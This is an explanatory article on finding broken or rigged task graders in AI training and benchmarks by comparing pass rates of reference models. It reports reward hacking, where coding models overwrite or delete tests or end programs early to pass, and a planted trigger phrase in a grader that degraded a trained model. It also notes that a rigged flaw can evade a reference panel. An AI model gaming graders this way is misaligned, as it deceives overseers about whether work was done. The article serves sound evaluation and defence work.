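# Using the pass rates of reference models to find flawed or rigged graders

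## What a grader is and what pass rates can reveal about it

A grader is the program that decides whether an AI model's attempt at a task counts as a success. Developers of large language models use graders in benchmarks, where the verdicts add up to a score, and in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and learns from the verdicts. Graders go wrong, mostly by accident, but someone could also rig one on purpose. One way to look for bad graders is to run several models of known strength on every task and compare how often each model passes. Stronger models should pass a sound task more often than weaker ones. If they don't, or if every model passes or every model fails, the task is worth checking.

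### How a verdict becomes a lesson

An *environment* consists of a task, the workspace a model works in, and the grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. In the typical programming environment they describe, the workspace is a copy of a software project, frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests. In another example, the workspace is a clone of a spreadsheet program. The task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference table. Some people call only the workspace the environment, and many papers call the grader a verifier. For mathematics, a grader usually compares the final answer with an answer key. For work with no single right answer, the grader may be another language model that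 marks the attempt against a list of criteria.

In training, the model attempts the same task several times and the grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / (std + ε)

In this formula, r is the attempt's reward, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of ten attempts pass, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing attempt gets +2 and each failing one gets −0.5. Training then makes the two passing attempts more likely and the other eight less likely. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

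The quality of the work enters this calculation only through r, so a wrong answer gets the +2 if the grader accepts it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, likewise notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment in which Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% *reward hacks* (attempts that earn the grader's approval without doing the task) and 40% responses that the grader rejects. The grader rewarded hacks and correct responses equally. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the reward rose and the share of correct responses fell. Because the researchers planted the hacks in the model's starting behaviour, the result is weak evidence of how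 often this happens in ordinary training.

Not every grading error does this much damage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they flipped 30%. A model can learn to trigger an error that depends on how it writes its answer, but not one that occurs at random.

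### Five ways a grader goes wrong

A *strict grader* rejects some correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a benchmark built from real bug fixes in open-source Python projects, describes a task about making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the problem properly but gives the function a different name fails with an import error before any test checks the code's behavior.

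The opposite fault is a *lax grader*, which accepts some wrong or incomplete work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for tasks in the same benchmark. One patch, for a task in Django, a web framework, was supposed to handle the settings for encrypted connections. It set them only for the file names in the test, and it passed.

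Sometimes the comparison works but the answer key is wrong. The Stanford AI Lab found such keys in ThaiExam, a set of questions from Thai school and professional examinations, because the software that read the scanned originals had confused the Thai numeral for seven with the similar-looking numeral for three. A grader with a wrong key fails correct answers and passes any wrong answer that matches the key.

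An answer can also leak into the workspace, and then passes mean little even if the grader is fine. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments while training a model on them. In SWE-smith, one of the task collections, the model must repair a bug planted in working code. The bug was an uncommitted change, so a single version-control command restored the original file. Leaks were the most widespread problem they found. In 60 of the environments, the model received some form of the reference answer, often in error messages or feedback.

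All of these are accidents. A *rigged grader* is one that someone deliberately built or altered to reward something the task does not ask for, perhaps to attack whoever trains with it. The closest documented cases are from controlled experiments. In one that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Egashira and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and planted a flaw in the grader so that it rewarded the word "python". The model answered 85.6% of problems correctly after training with the unflawed grader, but 0.6% after training with the flawed one.

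A reward hack is something a model does during an attempt, whereas strictness, laxness and rigging are properties of the grader. Hacks and grader flaws often occur together, since a lax grader is easier to hack, but a model can also attack a grader that was sound to begin with. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding models that overwrote the tests, deleted the checks inside them or ended the program early to pass.

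Bad graders are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark above, are broken. The benchmark has both overly strict tests and tests that accept incomplete fixes. To find the broken tasks, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task repeatedly, and five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. Few people who build thousands of environments can check every task this way, so a signal for where to look first is useful.

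### Reading the pass rates

A benchmark normally takes the quality of its tasks for granted and uses them to measure models. The check instead uses *reference models*, whose strength the testers already know from other tasks, to measure the quality of a task. Together these models form the panel. Each model's *pass rate* is the share of its attempts that the grader accepts, and a task's *pass-rate profile* lists those rates from the weakest model to the strongest.

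The reasoning behind this comes from the theory of examinations. If an exam's total score is a fair measure of ability, people who do well overall should do better on each question. A question that the best candidates miss and the worst get right is probably a bad question. The Stanford AI Lab applies this to benchmarks, assuming that a model's average score is a stable measure of its performance and that, among models of equal ability, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Under those conditions, success on every sound question should rise with the total score. The first assumption can fail, for instance when a weak model's training covered exactly the skill a task needs, so an odd pattern of pass rates is a reason to inspect a task but doesn't prove the task is flawed. More elaborate versions of the idea, such as item response theory, estimate the strength of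 the models and the properties of the tasks from the same table of results.

Five invented tasks illustrate the pass-rate profiles that matter. The table shows how many times a weak, a middle and a strong model passed each task in ten tries each.

| Task | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | rises with strength |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody passes |
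| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | everybody passes |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | falls with strength |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | rises with strength |

Task 1 is sound, and its pass rates are what one would hope to see. The weak model sometimes passes and the strong one usually does, which leaves room for a weaker model to score lower and a stronger one to score higher.

The three zeros of task 2 could come from a strict grader, a wrong answer key, a workspace in which the necessary software doesn't run, or a good task that is too hard for these models. Task 3 is also ambiguous. It may be easy, the grader may be lax, the answer may be in the workspace, or the models may have seen the solution during training (contamination). Under GRPO, neither task teaches these models anything, and the loss is mostly money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company in the field, of roughly $2,400 in computing costs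 per task during training. In a benchmark, a broken task 2 lowers every model's score and a leaky task 3 raises it.

Task 4 is a *difficulty inversion*, meaning that a weaker model passes more often than a stronger one. A wrong answer key could easily cause this. Suppose the key holds the number one gets by overlooking a condition in the question. The weak model overlooks the condition in seven of its ten attempts and the strong model in two, and the grader passes only those attempts. Training the strong model on this task would then give +2 to its two careless attempts, so inversions are worth catching even when they are rare. But with only ten attempts per model, two models of equal ability would show a gap this wide in this direction a few times in a hundred by chance. In a collection of thousands of tasks, that would produce many false alarms.

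Task 5 has the same numbers as task 1, but its grader is rigged. Say it runs valid tests but also accepts any submission that contains a certain phrase in a comment. None of the three models wrote the phrase, so the valid tests decided all thirty attempts and the profile looked healthy. Further runs of the same models would look healthy too, unless one of them happened to write the phrase. The main limit of the method is that pass rates show only how the grader treated the attempts the reference models made, and a careful saboteur would choose a flaw that those attempts don't trigger.

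Accidental flaws can go unnoticed in the same way. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, when told to find shortcuts past the graders of 1,860 command-line tasks, succeeded on 409 (22%). Another language model judged which passes were hacks, and the researchers confirmed its judgement by hand in the first 49 of these environments. Models hack less when they are only trying to do the task. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a new model made eight attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of similar work, and passed 500 times. A judging model classed 24 of those passes as hacks, spread over 10 tasks. The models and tasks differ, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the gap, but a panel of reference models attempts tasks in the ordinary way and will miss some flawed graders that a model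 trying to cheat would get past.

Task 5 is a little less alarming because a trigger phrase that no model ever writes would also be hard for a model to learn by trial and error. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the harm to the model grew with the reward for the planted trigger and with how often the model already produced it before training. The dangerous case is a trigger that the model in training produces but the reference models don't.

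### Why one model is not enough

Many environment builders already look at pass rates, but often for only one model. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a task to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one mentioned discarding tasks once the rate reaches about 70%. Such a filter keeps tasks at a useful difficulty for training, but it is a much weaker test of the grader. Applied to the middle model's results, it would discard tasks 2 and 3 and keep tasks 1, 4 and 5. The middle model passes each of those three tasks five times in ten, so its results alone don't show the inversion.

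Low rates are just as hard to interpret. The weak model passes task 1 in 2 of 10 attempts because the task is sound but hard for a weak model. The strong model passes task 4 equally often, but there something is probably wrong with the task. Someone who saw only "2 out of 10" could not tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. They reported no such flaw in the rest, which may just have been hard for o3. More attempts would have measured o3's pass rate on each problem more precisely, but would not have shown which problems were flawed.

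Testing a second model of different strength shows whether the pass rate rises with strength, which a single model cannot show. That is enough to distinguish task 1 from task 4. It doesn't help with task 2, where all three models have a pass rate of zero, because three zeros are no more informative than one. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another person has attempted it blind and succeeded.

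## Choosing the models and measuring their pass rates

Two fixed points come before any model runs.

### Two attempts with known verdicts

Most environments include a *reference solution* from the task's author, which the grader should pass every time. The grader should also fail every run of a script that leaves the workspace untouched or submits an empty answer. Engineers often call these two runs the oracle and the no-op. They mark the ends of the pass-rate profile, beyond the strongest and weakest models. If the grader gets either one wrong, there is little point in measuring the models' pass rates.

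Tasks made from real code changes allow a similar check. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large open-weight model, explains that the company ran each task's tests on the project and required them to fail before the original programmer's change and pass after it.

Reference solutions sometimes fail. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the record of how volunteers and reviewers built Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks. On 125 of them, no model had passed honestly, and on 14 of those the reference solution failed too.

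One run of each is not enough, because a grader's verdict can depend on timing, random numbers or a network connection. If a grader wrongly rejects the reference solution 10% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the fault. If it does so half the time, five runs have a 97% chance. In the Terminal-Bench record, 78 of the 125 unsolved tasks passed every check that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied, but for 53 of those the record held only one run of the reference solution.

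A grader can pass both tests and still be bad. The SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import `get_annotation` would pass, since the reference solution uses that name. The Django task with the lax tests would pass too, because an unchanged project fails them. The rigged grader of task 5 would also pass.

The two tests also reject some sound tasks. A reference solution can stop working because a package it downloads has changed, even though the grader is fine, and it makes more sense to repair such a task than to discard it. The do-nothing test can reject tasks in which the right response is to hold back. For example, *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by one altered detail, and gave the mark to models that withheld an answer.

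### Models far enough apart

Two models are the minimum, and a third helps to show whether the task is odd or just one of the models. (Fitting an item response model takes many more.)

The top three models on a leaderboard may not be measurably better than those ranked just below them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared all 45 pairs among the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, and did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent is a model together with the software that runs it. On both benchmarks, no pair differed by more than chance could plausibly explain. On a third, OSWorld-Verified, two leading agents stood apart from the others, but no two neighbours in the ranking differed significantly. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 percentage points 80% of the time. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 3.6 points, down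 from 19.2 in September 2024.

Faulty graders in the benchmark make the ranking even less reliable. Dong and colleagues used results from a stronger set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches and between 10.8% and 23.2% across the top 30 agents. Removing the rejected passes reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. Dong and colleagues treat the stronger tests as correct, so 17.7% is too high if those tests reject some good patches.

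"Known strength" therefore has an error of at least a few points, so models a few points apart shouldn't count as a weaker and a stronger one. Gaps of tens of points are much safer. Oh (2026), in *Position*, supports this with results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Oh called the ranking of two models fragile if the model with the better average won no more than 60% of the subjects, if its lead was small compared with the variation between subjects, or if dropping a fifth of the subjects or fewer would reverse the order. Fragile rankings were most common within the top ten models and became less common as the comparison widened to the top 60. The share of fragile rankings was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57.

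Yang and Wang's 14 models were spread much more widely, solving anywhere from none to all of 25 hard mechanics problems. But the 25 problems could not separate the seven models that solved 22 or more. Two models solved none, so on problems this hard they are no more useful to a tester than a script that does nothing. On an easier set of 52 problems, 11 of the 13 models tested solved at least 45. The weakest model in a panel should pass some of the tasks under test, and the strongest should fail some.

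The models should also be ranked on tasks similar to the ones being vetted. In Yang and Wang's study, GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 hard problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. On the 30 impossible problems the order reversed, with GPT-5.5 rejecting 28 and Opus 4.8 only 7. Someone who ranked these two models by how well they solve problems, then used them to vet tasks about spotting errors, would see inversions on many tasks even if the graders were sound.

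The similar tasks used to judge which models are strong must not include the tasks under test. Otherwise, bad tasks affect that judgment, which matters when they are as common as in SWE-Bench Pro.

Models from one developer are likely to share training data, and therefore some mistakes. If a weak and a strong model have both memorised the same wrong answer, both will pass a task whose answer key contains it, and the task will look easy. Reflection ran into a related problem with office-work tasks that models from one family both wrote and judged. When a model from another family voted three times on each accepted task, only about 42% survived. Part of that drop may be due to a stricter judge, but it is still a good reason to draw the panel from at least two developers. It also makes sense to include the model that will train on the tasks, since the panel can otherwise miss a flaw that only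 this model triggers.

### The same conditions for every model

A pass rate depends on the agent software, the time limit and the token limit as well as on the model. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write.) Yang and Wang ran most of their models in each developer's own command-line program, so the programs may account for some of the difference in pass rates between developers. A better arrangement for a panel is the one Dong and colleagues used for a smaller experiment on Terminal-Bench tasks, in which they ran four models in the same agent program and gave each run its own processor core.

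Limits that are too tight can create inversions. In its full run on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or hit its cap on output. If a panel's strongest model is this verbose, a tight limit will make it fail tasks that a terser, weaker model finishes, and the grader will wrongly appear to be at fault. For version 4.0 of the benchmark, the developers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours.

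The time a model needs depends on the task. In Reflection's training run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. A one-hour limit would cut off few attempts overall, but probably a larger share of those at the hardest tasks. Many models now also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason and needs to be held constant. Reflection's model scored higher on a coding benchmark as effort increased, up to a high setting.

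Crashes are worth counting separately from failures. In one Terminal-Bench task, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the model had done any substantial work. The results table shows 0 out of 18, a pass rate that gives no evidence about the models and little about the grader.

### How many attempts

Even with a sound grader, a weaker model will sometimes beat a stronger one by luck. How often this happens depends on the gap between their true pass rates and on the number of attempts.

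Let W be the number of passes by the weak model and S the number by the strong one, in n attempts each. An inversion means W > S, which is the same as

W + (n − S) > n

Here n − S is the number of times the strong model fails. Suppose the weak model's true pass rate is 40% and the strong one's is 60%. Each strong attempt then has a 40% chance of failing, the same as a weak attempt's chance of passing, so the left-hand side behaves like the number of heads in 2n tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. With five attempts each, an inversion corresponds to six or more heads in ten tosses, which has a 16.6% chance. The same shortcut works whenever the two rates add up to 100%, as in this table.

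| True pass rates (weak, strong) | Chance of an inversion, 5 attempts each | 10 attempts each | 16 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 38% | 41% | 43% |
| 40%, 60% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| 30%, 70% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20%, 80% | 0.6% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |

Choosing models whose pass rates are further apart reduces false inversions much more than adding attempts does. With models that pass at 40% and 60%, going from 5 to 16 attempts only cuts the chance of a false inversion from 17% to 9%. With models that pass at 20% and 80%, the chance is 0.6% with just 5 attempts. In a collection of 10,000 sound tasks, 5 attempts would produce about 1,700 false inversions with the first pair of models and about 60 with the second.

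The calculation is optimistic, because two models that are far apart on average can be equally good at a particular task. In the top row of the table, more attempts make false inversions slightly more common, because exact ties become rarer. Very easy tasks have the same problem. If both models pass 95% of the time, five attempts each give an inversion 18% of the time, usually because the stronger model failed once.

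Checking a task that few models pass takes more attempts than checking an inversion. Even the 64 or 128 attempts that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned are sometimes too few. If a sound task has a true pass rate of 2%, there is a 27% chance that 64 attempts will all fail and an 8% chance that 128 will.

### Testing for luck, thousands of times

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a gap as wide as the observed one. Take task 4 from the earlier table, which the weak model passed 7 times in ten and the strong model twice. Together the two models passed 9 times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good at the task, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be as likely to be the successful ones as any other 9. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts out of 20. The number of ways that give the weak model exactly k of them is

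C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 7 this is 120 × 45 = 5,400. The more lopsided results, 8 and 9, add 450 and 10. In total, 5,860 of the 167,960 ways favour the weak model at least this much, a probability of 0.035.

That is the one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the tester decided in advance that only inversions matter. The two-sided version also counts equally wide gaps in the strong model's favour, which doubles it to 0.07. At the usual threshold of 0.05, task 4 is just significant on the one-sided test and just misses on the two-sided test, and ten attempts per model are too few to settle the question.

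The usual threshold of 0.05 is much too loose for a whole collection. In 10,000 sound tasks on which the two models were equally good, it would produce up to 500 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 here. That keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but ten attempts per model can never meet the new threshold. Even if the weak model passed all ten and the strong model none, the one-sided p-value would be 0.0000054. Sixteen attempts each can meet it, but only with a result such as 15 passes for the weak model and 2 for the strong one. With five attempts each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, which meets the corrected threshold only if there are no more than 12 tasks.

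Dong and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the Holm correction, for their 45 pairs of agents. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With thousands of tasks, it has almost no advantage over the stricter version.

A tester who only wants a list of tasks to inspect can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the list. Suppose that of 10,000 tasks, 100 have a p-value of 0.002 or less. Luck would account for about 20 of them (0.002 × 10,000), so a tester who accepts one-fifth false alarms would flag all 100. Ten attempts per model are enough to reach this threshold, since 9 passes against 1 gives a p-value of 0.0005, but five attempts per model are not. This calculation doesn't estimate how many of the flagged tasks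 have a bad grader.

### Admission rules in use

Reflection's report describes in detail how the company used this procedure. The company started with several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own automated pipelines, and kept nearly one million. It applied different pass-rate rules to different kinds of task, and each rule also removes some sound tasks.

| Rule | Kind of task | Sound tasks it also removes |
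|---|---|---|
| The reference solution must pass 5 times out of 5 | Terminal | Those with an unreliable or outdated reference solution |
| A do-nothing script must fail 5 times out of 5 | Terminal | Those in which the right response is to change nothing |
| A strong model must succeed within k attempts | Terminal | The hardest ones |
| A reference model must not solve the task reliably | Software engineering | Easy ones that a weaker model could still learn from |
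| The strong model must not do worse than the weak one | Mathematics and science | Those with a chance inversion, or that suit the weak model |
| The strong model must lead by at least 12.5 points, or the weak one must never succeed | Web search | Those on which the two models are about equally good |

Part of the reduction to one million came from other filters, including searches for duplicates, reviews by model judges and attempts to cheat the graders, so the total doesn't show how many tasks the pass-rate rules removed.

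The third rule probably does the most harm. Reflection doesn't give a value for k and concedes that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. If a strong model's true pass rate on a sound task is 5%, the rule discards the task 77% of the time when k is 5 and 4% of the time when k is 64. A rule against tasks that no model passes would have removed all 125 unsolved Terminal-Bench 3 tasks, including the 78 in which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found nothing wrong. This may be acceptable for training, but in a benchmark it would remove the tasks that leave the most room for better models to score higher.

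Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used similar rules in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They ran a weak and a strong model 16 times each on every task, and discarded a task if the weak model passed at least 15 times, if the strong model never passed, or if the weak model passed more often than the strong one. These rules, with stricter ones for mathematics and science, cut the collection from about 210,000 tasks to 92,000. Science lost the most tasks, 89%, because the strong model also had to lead by at least 50 percentage points on those.

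Their inversion rule discards a task if the weak model passes even once more than the strong one, without testing whether the difference is significant. By the table above, a sound task with true pass rates of 40% for the weak model and 60% for the strong one has a 9% chance of removal, and one on which both models pass 50% of the time has a 43% chance. Discarding that many sound tasks can also harm training. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering by difficulty improved the trained model's performance in the same field but made what it learned transfer less well to other fields. Both of their models also came from the Qwen family, so a mistake they shared would not have shown up as an inversion.

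Buyers set cruder targets. Chakra, in a post on what makes training tasks worth buying, gives "pass@5 <30%" as a reasonable range of what AI laboratories expect. Pass@5 usually means the chance of at least one success in five attempts, so a task's pass rate would have to be below about 7% per attempt. If it instead means the average over five attempts, the limit is 30%. Either way, the target is only an upper limit, so a grader that rejects everything would meet it. The minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees set would catch such a grader.

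Benchmarks also need a rule for retiring tasks. Terminal-Bench drops a task once every model of the latest generation, across all sizes and developers, passes it five times out of five. This rule removed two tasks during the preparation of version 4.0. It is fairly safe because it requires every model to pass all five attempts, which a single model with a true pass rate of 90% would do 59% of the time.

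### What the runs cost

Dong and colleagues paid about $115 at list prices for 156 runs on Terminal-Bench tasks, or 74 cents a run. Model runs cost more during the building of Terminal-Bench 3, at about $4 each, based on recorded spending of $105,933 for 25,887 runs. At those prices, running three models five times each costs $11 to $61 per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so the check adds about 0.5% to 30%. That is cheap compared with the computing used to train on a task. Checking a million such tasks would still cost $11 million to $61 million, so it makes sense to run the reference solution and the do-nothing script first. Mathematics questions should cost far less to check, because the model only has to write one answer.

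Testing in two stages saves money. The tester gives each of two models five attempts at every task, then 20 fresh attempts at only the tasks where the weaker model scored higher (an inversion). The verdict should be based on the fresh attempts, because the tester chose those tasks for their unusual first results. A sound task with true pass rates of 40% for the weaker model and 60% for the stronger would show an inversion in both stages only 1.2% of the time. It would take about 17 runs on average, instead of the 50 needed to give both models all 25 attempts. Two-stage testing does miss some faults. If the true rates on task 4 were 70% for the weaker model and 20% for the stronger, the first five attempts would show the inversion 92% of the time, and the tester would miss the fault the other 8%.

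## When almost every model fails: graders that reject correct work

A row of zeros, like that of task 2 in the first section, can come from a strict grader or from a task that is too hard. To pass, a model has to solve the problem and the grader has to accept the solution. If the grader never accepts wrong work, then

pass rate = s × a

where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and a is the share of those solutions that the grader accepts. Suppose a strong model fixes a bug in nine attempts out of ten, but only one fix in fifty happens to use a function name that the tests require. The pass rate is 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%, and ten attempts will all fail 83% of the time. A bug so hard that the model fixes it in 1.8% of attempts would give the same results. To tell the two tasks apart, someone has to look at the failed attempts.

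### Failing on the same hidden detail

The tests that import `get_annotation` belong to a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. For a small class with an argument written `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. That report is the whole task description in SWE-bench Verified. A programmer could add the missing step at several points in pyreverse's code and get the right diagram.

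But if an attempt has no function with the required name, Python stops with an import error while loading the test file, and none of the tests run. An attempt that draws every diagram correctly therefore gets the same error as one that changes nothing.

If forty attempts in the logs take different approaches and all end in the same import error, the tester should suspect the grader. Attempts at a hard but sound task more often fail in different places. A shared failure isn't conclusive, though, because one difficult step can also stop every attempt at the same test. The tester needs to check whether a solver could have worked out the requirement from the description or the surrounding code. A model might guess `get_annotation`, but nothing in the description calls for it.

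OpenAI gives another example from SymPy, an algebra library. The task description asks for a fix to `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic but misses one of them. The original change fixed three separately reported problems with the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A strict grader can also reject an answer on which several models agree. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing the whole public part of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in its developer's own agent program and in a neutral one, and had a language model read every failure. In a task from vuls, a vulnerability scanner, two of the four setups followed the instruction to fall back on the name of an application's folder and reported `Sample.app`.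 The test required `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, which the instruction did not mention.

Agreement of this kind suggests that the rejected answer reflects the natural reading of the task. It is weaker evidence if the setups use the same model, and different models can also misread a task in the same way. Dan and colleagues therefore had engineers check every task that the language model flagged.

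### OpenAI's two audits

The February 2026 audit covered the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, about 28% of the benchmark. Some of them had passed now and then, so this is a wider group than the problems with a pass rate of zero. Of the 59.4% with material flaws, most had tests that were too strict:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
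|---|---|---|
| Tests that enforce one particular implementation, as in the pylint task | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of behavior that the description doesn't ask for, as in the SymPy task | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

Three engineers had already reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests. Such flaws are evidently easy to miss when reviewers see only the task and no failed attempts.

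In the July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate the flagged tasks with access to each project's code, so they could run tests and check whether a missing detail followed from the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 of the tasks broken. Five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, and counted 249 as broken. The flag was therefore right 70% of the time by the researcher's count and 87% by the engineers'. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

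These percentages would probably be lower for a flag based on pass rates alone, since the filter also used the task text and the tests. They also include other kinds of flaw. The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

Neither audit examined the unflagged tasks as closely, which left out 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified and 445 in SWE-Bench Pro. The audits therefore measure how often flagged tasks are bad, but not how many bad tasks went unflagged. Because the audits did not mix sound tasks in with the suspicious ones, it is also hard to know how often the reviewers would have found fault with a sound task.

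### How much a failure reveals

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the rule of thumb that a task is usually broken if a frontier model never passes it in many attempts, such as 100. The rule is less reliable if the model also fails many sound tasks.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that graders reject correct work. The paper describes a collection of 32,079 programming tasks built automatically from open-source projects. Seven models made three attempts each at 300 of the tasks, 60 in each of Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Scala. Pass rates ranged from 8.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 25.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Reading the attempts revealed three recurring problems: some fixes failed tests in unrelated parts of the project, some tests required names that the description didn't give, and some descriptions relied on web pages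 that the model might not be able to open.

Badertdinov and colleagues then used a language model to label the tasks that had these problems. They compared a sample of these confounded tasks with a sample of clean tasks, choosing the two to be similar in programming language and size of change. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Clean tasks | Confounded tasks |
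|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 34% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 6% |

The labels clearly pick out tasks that models rarely solve, but not all of those tasks have a bad grader. Badertdinov and colleagues note that a fix may really have broken something if it fails tests elsewhere in the project.

The models also failed most of the clean tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all three attempts on 72% of the clean tasks and 92% of the confounded ones. In a collection with equal numbers of each, three failures by this model would raise the chance that a task is confounded only from 50% to 56%. The general rule is

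odds of a flaw after the failure = odds before × (failure rate on flawed tasks / failure rate on sound tasks)

The ratio is much higher when the models can solve most sound tasks, as two later studies show. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the description and tests of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They counted 117 problems as flawed because both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. In one, a date-picking form in Django crashed when a user submitted a very large year. The only requirement in the description is that the form not crash, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu then compared these judgements with the results of the benchmark's top 30 submissions.

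Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from Python projects. In one comparison, they looked at 1,413 tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had failed at least once in eight attempts. The model failed all eight attempts on 54% of them. Of these, 71% had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 18% of the rest. So the model never solved about 82% of the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, and about 29% of the others.

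| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate on flawed tasks | Failure rate on sound tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 fails three times out of three | 92% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B fails eight times out of eight | 82% | 29% | 2.8 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | An average top-30 submission fails | 69% | 12% | 5.8 |

The studies define flaws differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. The middle ratio is probably too low, because it leaves out tasks that the small model always solved, and most of those are sound. On SWE-bench Verified, about 23% of problems were flawed by Aggarwal and Hu's measure. If an average top submission fails a problem, the chance that the problem is flawed rises to about 64%. Of the problems that none of the 30 submissions solved, 85% were flawed.

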